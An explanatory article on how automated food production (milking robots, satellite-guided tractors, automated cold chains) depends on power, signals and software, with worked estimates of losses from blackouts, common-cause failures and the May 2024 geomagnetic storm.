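# Automated food production in large-scale catastrophes

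## How automated food production works and what makes it fragile

Automated food production means growing, processing, storing and distributing food with machines and software that need little or no moment-to-moment human control. Examples include tractors that steer by satellite, milking robots, computer-run dairies and bakeries, warehouses where software directs every pallet, and shop systems that reorder stock based on the till's records. Farmers and food companies bought most of this equipment to save labour and lower costs in ordinary years. Equipment that saves money in an ordinary year may depend on things that would be lost in a large-scale catastrophe, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a power cut lasting months.

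Resilience is the ability of a food system to keep people fed during a disturbance and to recover afterwards. Brittleness is the tendency to work well up to some level of disturbance and then fail suddenly and widely. Because a brittle system can perform very well for years, its brittleness is hard to recognise before it fails.

### From feed field to shop shelf

Milk production is a good example of these dependencies, because milk spoils within days and cows keep producing it whether or not anyone can collect it. Cows eat grass, maize and grain, and on many farms the tractor that sows and harvests this feed steers itself. A receiver works out the tractor's position from satellite signals such as GPS, often with a correction signal that narrows the error to a few centimetres, and a motor turns the wheel. The tractor needs diesel, the satellite signals, usually a data link for the correction,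 and, when something breaks, a technician with the right part and the maker's diagnostic software. Riashy (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Operational Resiliency Challenges in Agriculture*, adds that farm machines stay in service for decades, have to work with other brands and connect only intermittently, so one farm may rely on several suppliers and several generations of software.

In a barn with a milking robot, a cow walks into the stall when she chooses. The robot gives her some concentrate, washes her teats, finds them with a camera or laser, attaches the cups, milks her and lets her out. One robot serves roughly 60 cows around the clock. It needs electricity, water, detergent, replacement rubber parts, a working network, a service technician within reach and a farmer who can interpret its alarms. *Svensk mjölkproduktion idag och i framtiden* (Nordling, Elving and Persson, 2025), a study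 for Sweden's veterinary agency, warns that manual labour cannot automatically replace these inputs, and that the problem is worst where automation allowed the herd to grow. Milking 120 cows by hand twice a day, at eight minutes per milking, would take 32 hours of labour every day.

The milk then runs into a refrigerated tank, which typically holds two or three days' production. The tank is a buffer, meaning a stock or spare capacity (fuel, feed, cold, grain, people) that keeps a function going for a time after its supply stops. It can hold the milk if a tanker is late, but it helps less in a power cut because the cooling also needs electricity. According to Nordling and colleagues, few Swedish farms generate their own power, and the diesel generators they use as backup have limited capacity.

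Taking the milk to a dairy requires a tanker, a driver, fuel and a route plan. At the dairy, controllers (small computers that run physical equipment such as a freezer, a fan or a feeder) open valves, heat the milk to about 72°C for 15 seconds and send back any that did not get hot enough. The plant also needs clean water, heat, packaging, cleaning chemicals and people who understand the processing line. *State of the Threat* (Food and Ag-ISAC, 2026), from a US body through which food companies share security information, describes such controllers running processing lines, irrigation and grain handling. Many are years old, and some have no software fix available. Companies also add networked sensors and feeders without entering them in any inventory, so they may not have a full list of what they depend on.

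From the dairy, milk enters the cold chain, the refrigerated stores, vehicles and cabinets that keep food cold from producer to buyer. Software in a large cold store allocates the space, directs the forklifts and matches pallets to lorries. In the Farmers Weekly article *How vulnerable is Britain's food system to cyberattack?*, Tom Southall of the Cold Chain Federation, a British trade body, said that staff in a small warehouse might work around a failure for a few hours, but that this is no longer possible in an automated centre with tens of thousands of pallets. Such a centre puts each pallet wherever there is room, so without the database nobody can tell which pallets hold milk. The last links are the shop's refrigerated cabinets, tills, card payments and ordering system. The ordering system works from sales, so when the tills fail, the shop also stops sending accurate orders.

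The milk supply chain is tightly coupled, meaning that a failure at one step quickly affects the next because there is little buffer between them. If the dairy stops, farm tanks fill within days and farmers pour milk away while shop shelves empty. The bread supply chain has more buffer because dry grain keeps for months in a silo and flour keeps for at least weeks. Only the loaf is perishable, so shops feel the effects of a stopped bakery within a day or two, but a bad month on the farms does not affect them that quickly.

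### What the machines do, and how many farms have them

Automated systems differ in what still works when they fail. A guided tractor assists a driver, who can still steer by eye without the guidance signals, though more slowly and with more overlap between passes. A milking robot works unattended, so when it stops, milking stops until someone repairs it or milks the cows with other equipment. When software that decides what to plant, feed or order fails, the machines may keep running normally but follow wrong or outdated instructions.

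Guided steering is now normal on the farms that grow most of the grain in the United States. USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology* reports that 52% of midsize farms and 70% of large crop farms used it in 2023, up from single digits in the early 2000s. USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) found that only 22% of all US farms used any precision technology in 2025, down from 27% in 2023, but it counts every place that sells at least $1,000 of produce a year. The share was 50% in North Dakota, 42% in Iowa and Illinois, and 4% in West Virginia. New Jersey's share fell from 27% to 9% in two years, which suggests that part of the national decline is survey noise. Precision Farming Dealer's *CNH Farmer Pulse Report Finds Precision Technology Is Becoming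 Essential* reports that the machinery maker CNH found auto-guidance on 89% of the 217 US and Canadian farms it surveyed in May 2026, though the sample is small and probably over-represents keen buyers of machinery. The higher figures better reflect the share of output grown with this technology, which matters more for the food supply than the share of farms using it.

Driverless field machines are still uncommon. Their use is growing in Australia, but cost and patchy connectivity hold it back, according to Grain Central's *Autonomous farm machinery uptake caught between interest, adoptions* (2026). American dealers quoted in Precision Farming Dealer's *Have Dealers' Opinions on Autonomy Changed in 2025?* disagree about the pace. One said that everything the dealership sells to row-crop farms already has autonomous functions, but with an operator on board. That dealer thought machines without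 an operator were 10 to 20 years from the mainstream, while another expected to see them within three years.

Automation has gone furthest in milking, though the use of robots varies greatly between countries. In Norway, robots milked 67.8% of cows in 2025 and produced 69% of delivered milk (Mikalsen, Smistad and Roalkvam, *Statistikksamling fra Ku- og Geitekontrollen 2025*). In Denmark, 40% of milk-recorded herds, with 34% of the cows, had robots on 15 July 2026 (SEGES, *Mælkekvalitet og antal AMS i Danmark*, 2026). About one in three Dutch dairy farms had them in 2023 (Melkvee, *Robot populairst bij nieuwbouw of renovatie*), as did more than one in five Canadian dairy farms in the 2021 census (Dairy Farmers of Canada). *Comparative Evaluation of a Domestic Automatic Milking System and a Commercial System* puts the share in South Korea at 3.3% of farms in 2024. It also gives a world total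 of about 50,000 robots, with 90% in Europe, 9% in Canada and 1% elsewhere. That split cannot be right today, because 1% is 500 robots, enough for some 30,000 cows, and the United States alone has many more cows than that in robotic barns.

Robots produced only 6% of American milk in 2021. USDA Economic Research Service's *Robotic milking gains ground, especially among midsized dairies* explains why midsized farms lead, with robots on 13% of those with 150 to 499 cows. The smallest farms rely on unpaid family labour, so replacing it saves little cash, while the largest already have low labour costs per unit of milk and would have to rebuild their milking parlours. People could not simply go on producing the other 94% by hand. Some 88% of US dairy operations used parlours in 2021, according to the Merck Veterinary Manual's *Modern Dairy Industry*, and a parlour also needs electricity for its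 vacuum pump. Robots need software, specialised parts and a specialised technician as well.

The use of decision software is harder to count. About 45% of large US crop farms and 5% of small ones used equipment that varies seed or fertiliser across a field, according to government figures cited in Informa Markets' *USDA* article. About 17% of the world's farmers now use generative AI for farm tasks, according to a McKinsey survey reported in Equipment Finance News' *Farmers are embracing AI more than any other tech, McKinsey says* (2026), but asking a chatbot about a spray programme makes a farm much less dependent on software than letting it run the feeders.

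### Counting the food that goes missing

The simplest common measure for comparing a blackout with a pandemic is lost supply, L = Σ (Nₜ − Aₜ), where Nₜ is the food that would normally reach people on day t and Aₜ is the food that does. The sum covers every day of the disturbance and the recovery. Supply can be measured in tonnes for a single food or in calories for a whole diet.

Suppose a city gets 100 tonnes of milk a day from one automated dairy, and the dairy stops for ten days. Without reserves, the city loses 1,000 tonnes. If cold stores hold three days' supply and can still ship it, the loss falls to 700 tonnes. A manual fallback, which keeps a function going by hand or with simple equipment when the automated system stops, can reduce the loss further. If staff need three days to set it up and can then supply 40 tonnes a day, the city with the same stock loses 60 tonnes on each of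 days four to ten, or 420 tonnes in total. A large part of the stock's value is that it supplies the city while staff set up the fallback. A fallback that nobody has practised may deliver much less than the plan assumes.

The same example illustrates brittleness. With three days of stock and no fallback, the city has no shortfall during the first three days of a stoppage, but it is short the full 100 tonnes every day after that. Someone who had seen only short stoppages would have no evidence that longer ones cause shortfalls.

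The count also has to include milk lost after the machines restart. Cows that go unmilked develop udder infections and dry off, so if farms deliver 10% less for the next 30 days, that adds another 300 tonnes. The total doesn't reflect how severe the shortage is at any one time. Ten days with no milk and a hundred days with 10% less give the same total, but a city can cope with the second far more easily by rationing.

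### A thousand sites and one shared flaw

So far we have considered a single dairy failing on its own. In a common-cause failure, many units fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a weakness. This changes the risk in a way that averages don't show.

If 1,000 sites each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month, an average of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 fail each month. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so most months have between 7 and 13 failures. The chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. If the sites instead all use the same controller, and their only risk is a flaw in it with a 1% chance each month of stopping every site, the average is still 10 failures a month. But all 1,000 sites stop together in one month out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other months. Over ten years, the chance of at least one total stoppage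 is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%.

Although the averages are equal, the amount of food lost differs, because sites can make up for one another's lost output only when some are still running. If each site can raise its output by 5%, then 990 working sites have spare capacity worth nearly 50 sites, and consumers lose almost no food to independent failures. In a total stoppage, no site can use its spare capacity. Repair crews, spare parts and hired generators would also fall short, because companies plan for only as many as they need in an ordinary month.

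Real systems lie between the two cases. Even if only a tenth of each site's risk comes from the shared flaw, total stoppage has a 0.1% chance each month and about an 11% chance over ten years. Attackers can also make the shared part fail deliberately, as the 2026 attacks on refrigeration equipment showed.

In the SEGES figures, herds that use robots from one maker, Lely, hold 24% of Denmark's milk-recorded cows. A flaw in Lely's products could affect the herds of at most that share of cows, and might affect fewer because robots of different ages may not run the same software or contain the same parts. The figure doesn't show how likely such a flaw is. In Britain, Southall told Farmers Weekly, most food passes through perhaps 100 to 200 cold stores, run by at most 40 or 50 companies. The trade thinks it can adapt to the loss of one company, but fears losing four or five at the same time.

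### Two expectations about automation

Those who expect automation to protect the food supply point out that farms also depend on labour. A milking parlour that needs four workers is in trouble when three are ill, and the rural workforce is ageing in many countries. McFadden and Raff (2026), in *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States*, found that farmers who adopt precision equipment spend less on labour and veterinary care and work fewer hours themselves. They also found that robots raise a dairy's net returns by 13%, after correcting for unobserved differences between farms. A more profitable farm can more easily afford a backup generator. However, Trevor DeVries, who studies dairy robots at the University of Guelph, told eDairyNews that many farmers who adopt robots get different and more flexible work, but not necessarily less of it.

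Automation also provides early warning, because a milking robot measures every cow at every milking. SLU's *Robotic milking requires more than just technology* reports that on Swedish farms with robots, sensors have replaced daily contact between people and animals as the way to detect udder infection. *Internet of Things (IoT)*, a review of dairy sensors, credits real-time monitoring with fast help when a machine fails. How useful a warning is depends on how long the buffer lasts. An alarm in the first hour of a cooling failure saves the milk if somebody can fix the compressor before the tank warms. In a regional blackout, the same alarm adds little even if the sensor and the phone network still have power, because the farmer can already see that the power is out.

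The opposite expectation, that automation adds dependencies and removes slack, goes back to the American sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow classified systems by how tightly coupled they are and how complex their interactions are. In a tightly coupled process, the steps cannot wait, their order is fixed, there is only one way to reach the result, and there is little slack in supplies and staff. Interactions are complex when parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time, often because one part serves several functions. For example, a barn network may carry both the robot's commands and the alarm about the robot. Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, small faults will occasionally combine faster than anyone can understand them.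 He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

Perrow's theory fits food only partly. His own chart placed continuous bread baking beside dams and power grids, as tightly coupled but simple, so a fault spreads fast but along a path operators can follow. Traditional farming was more loosely coupled, with thousands of separate farms, hay that could wait a day and neighbours with a spare tractor. The worry is that automation moves food production towards being both complex and tightly coupled, the combination Perrow considered dangerous, by linking steps through common software and making spare staff and stocks look wasteful. Nordling and colleagues describe something similar in Sweden, which has lost four in five of its dairy cows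 and 99 in 100 of its dairy herds since the 1950s, and where fewer and less flexible farms have meant less reserve capacity. They attribute the weakness to uniformity rather than to any particular technology, and say farms with large herds can even be more resilient if they have the money to store feed and supplies. Perrow's theory is also disputed. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents, and coupling and complexity are hard to measure well enough to test the theory cleanly.

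Much of the disagreement depends on which input fails. Robotic farms have the advantage when there are no workers but power and parts still arrive. If power or parts are unavailable while workers remain, farms that still have simple equipment and enough workers do better, but a conventional parlour with 500 cows is hardly better off than a robotic barn.

### From hours to years

How long a disturbance lasts determines which reserves run out. An insulated tank stays cold for hours, a farm's generator fuel usually lasts days, and grain in a silo lasts months. The size of the affected area determines whether anyone outside it can send help.

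Disruptions to automated food production differ in how far they spread and how long they last. A blown fuse stops one barn for an afternoon, and a neighbour can lend a generator. A storm may black out a region for days or weeks, leaving too few generators for everyone, but crews and fuel will be on the way from elsewhere. A flaw in shared software affects sites that run it, wherever they are, so it can stop farms on three continents without affecting their neighbours. A pandemic reaches every country and may last for years, but it removes only some of the workers at any one time and doesn't damage the machines.

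The two most extreme cases are abrupt sunlight reduction and global catastrophic infrastructure loss. In abrupt sunlight reduction, soot, ash or dust suddenly dims and cools the Earth, as after a nuclear war or a very large eruption. Harvests could fail for several years even where every machine still works. Global catastrophic infrastructure loss is a long, worldwide loss of electricity and of the industry that depends on it. Sunlight is unaffected, but no unaffected region remains to send parts or fuel, and stocks run out long before the loss ends. The food supply then depends on how much people can grow and move without the machines.

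## Power cuts lasting hours to weeks

Most power cuts end before they threaten anyone's food. According to White (2026) in *Solar, Storage, and the Day the Grid Goes Dark*, electricity customers in the United States went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, and major events accounted for 80% of that time. This average can understate outages on farms, because the last customers reconnected after a storm are often at the end of a long rural line and may wait a week or more.

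### How long each buffer lasts

A power cut stops fans, pumps, milking machines, compressors, conveyors and tills at once. How soon damage starts depends on how much buffer each system has.

Poultry and pigs in closed barns are in danger soonest when the power fails. They give off heat, moisture and carbon dioxide, which only the fans remove. Nimmermark, Gustafsson and Nilsson (2008) studied ventilation failures in Swedish barns and calculated that the temperature can rise by up to 10°C in less than 30 minutes. The rise is fastest in light buildings that hold nearly full-grown broilers or 90 kg pigs, and the barn can become dangerously hot even when it is only 5°C outside. According to the University of Kentucky, poultry survive 20 to 30 minutes above 97°F (36°C) in still air. In a house that is at 27°C when the fans stop, birds could therefore start dying within about an hour.

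The closest available figure for how quickly pigs die without ventilation comes from guidance on killing diseased herds. *A Systematic Literature Review on Depopulation Methods for Swine* explains that vets should ideally shut off ventilation to kill a herd only where at least 95% of the pigs in the closed barn would die in under an hour. That time is a requirement rather than a measured result, because the review found no experiments that had tested the method.

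A factory loses the food on its production line when the power fails. During Portugal's blackout in April 2025, automated slaughter lines stopped and plants rejected many carcasses, the meat industry's association told Agroportal, a farming news site. Dairies could not unload milk, which disrupted collection from farms, according to Agroportal.

Refrigerated food lasts somewhat longer. The US government advises households that food keeps for about four hours in a closed refrigerator and 48 hours in a full freezer. Open-fronted shop cabinets warm sooner. A large frozen-food warehouse warms much more slowly, because thousands of tonnes of food absorb a lot of heat before thawing.

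The Irish Farmers Journal advises that farm animals should not go without water for more than 12 hours, especially if they eat dry feed. On many farms, an electric pump fills the troughs from a well, so a power cut also stops the water supply.

Cows can go longer without milking than without water. Farmers can milk once a day until the power returns. Yields drop in the meantime, but the Irish Farmers Journal expects little long-term effect. In the Otago Daily Times' *Dairy farmer grateful for community help*, a New Zealand farmer said that unmilked cows begin to dry off after five or six days and give no more milk that season. After Cyclone Gabrielle in 2023, the NZ Herald reported that farmers in Northland had gone days without being able to milk.

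Fuel pumps and card readers stop immediately, but this does not directly spoil food. A shop with full shelves can sell only for cash, and a filling station cannot pump diesel from its tanks. The loss of the pumps affects farms days later, when their generators run low on fuel.

### Generators, fuel and solar panels

A farm can buy a generator that runs everything or a cheaper one that runs only the essentials. University of Wisconsin-Extension's *Standby generators* (2010) advises that the milk cooler and fans need continuous power, while the silo unloader and the feeding system can wait until after milking. North Dakota State University's *Selecting the Right Generator* points out that the generator must also be able to start the farm's largest motor. Motors draw several times their running current as they start, so a generator that can carry the running load may still stall when the vacuum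 pump starts.

The most common type of generator on Irish dairy farms runs off a tractor's power take-off, the rotating shaft that drives implements, according to the Irish Farmers Journal. It costs about half as much as a generator with its own engine. But it ties up a tractor, which is a problem on a farm whose only tractor spends several hours a day feeding cows, and somebody has to be there to connect it. Mechanically ventilated poultry houses need a generator that starts automatically, because broilers, unlike cows, can't wait for somebody to connect one on a hot afternoon.

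These automatic systems can also fail. Alabama Extension's *Stop the Economic Drain of Catastrophic Losses in the Poultry Industry* (2020) reports the loss of 1.38 million birds over two years in sudden mass deaths unrelated to disease, across poultry houses with a total of more than 300 million square feet of floor. Faults in the generator, or in the switch that transfers the house to it, caused 45% of the losses, and better maintenance could have prevented most of those. A yearly service costs $750 to $950, while losing all the birds on a four-house farm costs the poultry company about $427,000.

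A typical house covers 20,000 square feet and holds 24,000 birds, according to the same publication. At five flocks a year, about 3.6 billion birds would have passed through these houses in the two years, so the disasters killed roughly one bird in 2,600. That loss is trivial for the food supply, though ruinous for the farms concerned. But most of these failures were local, and fuel and mechanics were available nearby.

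Fuel is harder to get in a regional blackout. Filling stations stopped working in parts of Lithuania after a storm in August 2026, according to Lrytas' *Chaosas, kokio nebuvo seniai* (2026). The Robson Ranch Pioneer Press' *Winter Storm Uri Costly for Ag Producers* reports that farmers in Denton County had trouble finding fuel for generators and tractors during the Texas freeze of 2021. A farm can also use up its reserve before an outage. WATTAgNet, a poultry trade site, mentions a farm that joined its utility's load-management programme, in which customers use less grid power when demand is high, and then ran out of generator fuel in a real outage.

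About 500 farms in Southland, New Zealand, lost power in a windstorm on 23 October 2025. Kissun (2025) reports that farmers scrambled for generators, and that one family in the district had not missed a milking through a power cut in 25 years. Farmers had little reason to own a generator because the grid had been reliable. The farmer Bart Luijten said in the Otago Daily Times' *Banding together after storm* that he shared one generator with four others. He drove an hour to fetch it and finished milking at 2 a.m., and then his wife took it to the next farm.

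Solar panels often help less in a blackout than their owners expect, because a standard inverter, which turns the panels' output into mains current, shuts down when the grid does. This keeps it from electrifying lines that crews are repairing. To power a farm in a blackout, the system needs an inverter that can disconnect from the grid and run alone, and in practice a battery. EECA, New Zealand's energy-efficiency agency, describes an 800-cow farm that spent NZ$225,000 on 75 kW of panels and 200 kWh of batteries. The farm expects to save 72,000 kWh a year, or about 200 kWh a day on average, but the panels would produce less during a winter storm.

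### What recent blackouts cost

On 28 April 2025, the power failed at 11:33 Lisbon time across mainland Spain and Portugal and in parts of southern France, Agroportal reports. Power returned to some areas after about three hours and to the last ones early the next morning, according to the Bolivian newspaper El País (2025). Spain's meat industry estimated that it lost up to €190 million, partly because refrigerators lost power, according to Insurance Journal's *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). Supermarkets' first estimate was at least €53 million, The Olive Press' *Experts in Spain call for 'crisis plan'* (2025) reports.

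The Spanish estimate of €190 million looks high compared with the Portuguese figures. Agroportal reports that Portugal's meat association estimated losses of €50,000 to €100,000 at each of the 58 largest firms and €10,000 to €20,000 at each of 63 smaller ones. That totals €3.5 million to €7.1 million, and Spain produces less than ten times as much meat as Portugal. All these numbers are early estimates by trade bodies, some of which were asking for compensation. Most Spanish food shops were operating normally the next day, so the losses had little effect on how much people ate.

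The Texas blackouts of February 2021, which the grid operator ordered during a deep freeze, lasted longer, at nearly three days, and reached further up the supply chain. Most livestock survived and farmers kept milking, but processing stopped, the head of the state's dairy association told The Texas Tribune (*Please support us*, 2021). Many plants ran on natural gas, which had also stopped. Dairy farmers dumped about 14 million gallons (53 million litres) of milk, roughly half a gallon for every Texan, according to the state's agriculture commissioner in Audacy's *Texas agriculture loss estimates from Winter storm exceed $600M*. Farm generators would not have saved that milk, because the plants could not take it. Economists put the livestock losses at about $228 million, AGDAILY reports, but this includes animals that died and milk that trucks could not collect, so it doesn't isolate the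 effect of the power cuts.

American power stations are now more reliable in cold weather. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reports that better preparation and transfers of power between regions helped operators avoid planned blackouts in early 2026. These measures do little to prevent outages when trees bring down local power lines.

Storm Éowyn cut off power to more than 768,000 homes, farms and businesses in Ireland on 24 January 2025. The Irish Farmers Journal reported that over 130,000 of them were entering a seventh day without power. At one point about 31,000 customers had no water, and repair crews came from Austria and Finland, according to the Government of Ireland's *Intensive whole-of-government recovery response continues following Storm Éowyn*. A Galway farmer with over 100 cows told Agriland that a generator cost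 €150 a day to hire and €100 a day to run, and that he was drawing water for the cattle from the river. The wind tore roofs off sheds and livestock died, but the press accounts don't separate deaths caused by the storm itself from any caused by the power cut.

Lithuania had a similar storm on 22 August 2026. That evening, outages peaked at 268,000 customers, and about 74,000 still had no power the following Wednesday, according to Daily Baltic's *Storm leaves 74,000 Lithuanian customers without power* (2026). By then two cities had full supply again. On 30 August about 24,000 customers still had no power, according to Ambrulaitytė in *Elektros Lietuvoje vis dar neturi apie 24 tūkst. ESO klientų*. Daily Baltic's *Storm recovery advances, but thousands remain without power* (2026) reports that officials in Anykščiai district moved four generators from one settlement to the next as power returned,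 to keep water and sewage works running.

Lrytas' *Košmariškos audros pasekmės ūkiuose* (2026) puts the poultry deaths in the tens of thousands. Aržuolaitienė's *Savaitgalį paukštyne dingus elektrai* reports that the veterinary service provisionally blamed the loss of power for deaths at one poultry farm. Kristina, a farmer in Marijampolė district, told Lrytas that she cooled her milk in a stream and asked neighbours to bring their small tractor so that she could milk. Her cows went a whole day without water before she borrowed some from a local company.

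### A robotic dairy without mains power

Suppose a storm cuts power to a farm with 180 cows and three milking robots. The machinery magazine profi (2023) measured one robot using 33.6 kWh of electricity (2.1 kWh per 100 litres of milk) and 604 litres of water a day for 150 milkings. Three such robots would use about 101 kWh a day and collect 4,800 litres of milk.

Each kilogram of that milk gives up 3.9 kJ of heat per degree, so cooling all 4,800 kg from 35°C to 4°C means removing 4,800 × 3.9 × 31 ≈ 580,000 kJ, or 161 kWh. A compressor that moves 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity needs about 65 kWh. The last two rows below are assumptions, and a farm with large summer fans would use more electricity.

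| Load | kWh per day |
|---|---|
| Three milking robots | 101 |
| Milk cooling | 65 |
| Water pump | 10 |
| Fans, lights, manure scrapers, feeding, computers | 64 |
| Total | 240 |

The average load is 10 kW, but the generator has to be larger because several motors may run at once and each needs extra current to start. Dairy Australia recommends 40 to 50 kVA (roughly 32 to 40 kW) for 250 cows, which scales to about 29 to 36 kVA for 180. After Éowyn, one dairy farmer in County Clare relied on a tractor-driven 33 kVA generator, according to the Irish Farmers Journal.

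A litre of diesel holds about 10 kWh, and a lightly loaded generator turns perhaps a quarter of that into electricity, so the farm burns about 96 litres a day (240 kWh ÷ 2.5 kWh per litre). The Galway farmer's €100 a day would buy a similar amount, with farm diesel at about €1 a litre. A full 1,000-litre tank would last ten days, or less if the tractors that feed the cows also use it. The New Zealand farm's 200 kWh of batteries, fully charged, would run this farm for 20 hours.

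Without a generator, the farmer needs people to milk by hand. If a skilled milker takes eight minutes per cow, milking 180 cows twice a day takes 48 person-hours. If each person can milk by hand for four hours a day, the farm needs 12 skilled milkers, and few dairy farms could find even two. Beginners who need 15 minutes per cow would take 90 person-hours. Milking once a day roughly halves the work. The cows also drink about 90 litres each per day, so if the well pump has stopped, someone has to bring about 16 tonnes of water a day.

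### Whether automated farms lose more

A conventional farm with 180 cows would need the same 48 hours of hand milking and the same water. Kristina's farm needed electricity for everything, and her account mentions no robots. The clearest disadvantage of robots is that they milk slowly, around the clock. At the rate profi measured, three robots need almost ten hours to milk 180 cows once. A parlour can milk such a herd in two or three hours, so five New Zealand farms could share one generator. A robotic farm needs its own generator or can share one with at most one neighbour.

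However, farms with more automation may notice a failure sooner and respond without waiting for a person. Nimmermark and colleagues sent questionnaires to 180 Swedish poultry, pig and cattle farmers, and 72% replied. Most poultry houses had alarms for power failure and overheating, and many had automatic emergency ventilation. Only about 20% of pig farmers had a power-failure alarm, and very few cattle farmers had any alarm. Cattle farmers mostly relied on opening doors and windows by hand and starting a tractor-driven generator. Some farmers complained of false alarms and vents that opened automatically in winter and chilled the barn.

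More than 90% of the 120 farmers who answered a survey question on power failures had at least one a year, and none had lost animals to them. The survey is the closest thing to a comparison of automated and manual farms, but it doesn't show which fare better, because neither group lost animals. It also reflects ordinary outages rather than a week without power. Its automated farms kept poultry, while its manual ones mostly kept cattle, which tolerate a loss of ventilation far better. No published study appears to compare losses on automated and manual farms of the same kind and size in the same blackout.

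The limited evidence available suggests that a farm's losses depend mainly on the species it keeps and its backup systems. A pig farm with simple electric fans, a closed barn and no alarm could lose its animals overnight, while a highly automated broiler house with a well-maintained generator might lose none.

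## Failures of satellite positioning, data links and farm software

A diesel tractor with fuel in its tank can keep working through a power cut, but it may stop or work badly if it loses a satellite signal, a data link or access to the maker's software. These failures reduce the food supply mainly when they delay a job that has to be done within a few days or weeks, such as sowing. They rarely spoil food within hours, the way a stopped fan or freezer can.

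### How a tractor finds its row

Each positioning satellite broadcasts the time and its own location. The tractor's receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. For satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = dᵢ + c·b + Iᵢ + εᵢ

where dᵢ is the true distance, c is the speed of light, b is the error in the receiver's clock and εᵢ covers small remaining errors. Iᵢ is the error from the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, which delays the signal. With four satellites, the receiver can solve for its three coordinates and its clock error, but the result can still be a few metres off. That is accurate enough for a road map but not for maize, which American farmers usually sow in rows 30 inches (76 cm) apart.

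A correction signal removes most of the remaining error. A reference station at a precisely known location compares its measured distance to each satellite with the true distance and transmits the difference. A tractor a few kilometres away receives the satellite signals through nearly the same air, so it can subtract the same error. The most precise method, real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), also tracks the radio wave itself, whose cycles are about 19 cm long. It is accurate to two or three centimetres. The correction arrives by radio, over the mobile network or, with some subscription services, from another satellite. A steering controller then compares the tractor's position with the planned line and turns the wheels. Motion sensors help it stay on the line when reception drops out for a few seconds.

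A geomagnetic storm, which begins when a cloud of material from the Sun hits the Earth's magnetic field, makes the ionosphere so uneven that the correction is no longer accurate at the tractor. *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ionosphere's electron content rose from under 10 standard units to over 60 in columns beneath the aurora in May 2024. At the main GPS frequency, each unit adds about 16 cm to the measured distance, so the error grew from less than 1.6 m to almost 10 m. If the tractor's signals pass through such a column and the reference station's don't, the correction is wrong by metres. The signals also flicker, so the receiver loses count of the wave cycles and has to restart the count.

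| Disturbance | Satellite signals | Correction signal | Steering controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm | Uneven delays and flickering | Wrong for the tractor's location, or unusable | Wanders off the line or switches off |
| Jamming | A stronger transmitter drowns them out | May still arrive, but there is no position to correct | Switches off once the motion sensors drift |
| Lost correction | Normal | Missing | Can use old corrections for a while, then becomes too inaccurate for planting |

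Spoofing, in which someone transmits false satellite signals, is harder to notice than jamming because the controller may keep steering smoothly along the wrong line.

### The storm of May 2024

The Gannon Storm, the strongest geomagnetic storm in 20 years, began on 10 May 2024, in the middle of corn planting in the American Midwest. Planting in Illinois, Iowa and Nebraska was already behind schedule.

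The first reports of guidance failures came from North Dakota at about 3 p.m. Chicago time, and later ones came from as far south as Georgia. According to Griffin and colleagues, farms had about four hours of poor or missing guidance that afternoon and evening, and some trouble lingered over the next two days. In *Spatio-Temporal Evolution of Mid-Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors*, Younas (2025) found that one method of precise positioning had errors of up to 70 m in the central United States. In 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Farmers’ Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*, the Nebraska farmer Kevin Kenney said tractors were shut down at the ends of the fields.

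The power grid held up much better. *The Gannon Storm* (2026), a survey of volunteer observers, collected 42 reports of disruption. More than half concerned positioning and only a few electricity. The sample is small and self-selected, but Griffin and colleagues also report that the grid came through reasonably well. A much stronger storm might damage the grid too.

Planting was the main task affected. Some planters could still sow, but in crooked or unevenly spaced rows. They also lost automatic section control, which shuts off individual rows where the planter crosses ground it has already sown. A driver can't do this by hand, and seed is expensive, so some farmers may have chosen to wait.

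Griffin and colleagues cite reports that correction signals from single radio towers and the free American aviation system were more vulnerable than those from subscription satellite services and networks of ground stations. But subscribers had problems too. A John Deere dealer in Kansas and Nebraska told customers that the accuracy of Deere's satellite corrections was "extremely compromised", according to Construction Equipment's *Solar Activity Knocks Out GPS*.

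### Where the loss estimate comes from

Griffin and colleagues modelled a typical farm and scaled up the result because nobody had counted the acres that went unplanted. A 40-foot planter moving at 6.25 mph, with 70% of its time and width used effectively, plants 6.25 × 40 × 0.7 ÷ 8.25 = 21.2 acres an hour, so losing four hours puts the farm 84.8 acres behind. Corn planted in the week of the storm can reach 98% of its potential yield, compared with 74% for corn planted three weeks later. At Illinois's average of 203 bushels per acre, the difference is 48.7 bushels per acre. If the 84.8 acres are planted three weeks late, the farm loses 4,132 bushels, worth about $16,500 at $4 a bushel.

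The researchers then multiplied the loss per farm by the number of farms that use satellite guidance and the share of those farms whose correction signal was vulnerable. They did not know this share, so they tried 25% and 75%. They also varied the planter's width and the length of the delay. Across 12 states, the estimates range from 17.4 million bushels, worth $69.6 million, to 424 million bushels, worth $1.7 billion.

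The best-known figure, $565 million, comes from only one of these scenarios, which combines the lower share of vulnerable farms with the wider planter and the longest delay. Klaudt (2025), in *Could last year’s Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?*, calls the figure an "assumed" loss. If the three-week delay reduced yield by 10%, as another Illinois study suggests, instead of 24%, the same scenario would give a loss of about $235 million. NASA quotes the lead researcher, Terry Griffin, as saying that affected farms lost about $17,000 on average, but this matches the model's figure for a farm with the wider planter and the longest delay. Griffin notes that an earlier estimate of $500 million had already spread through talks and news stories.

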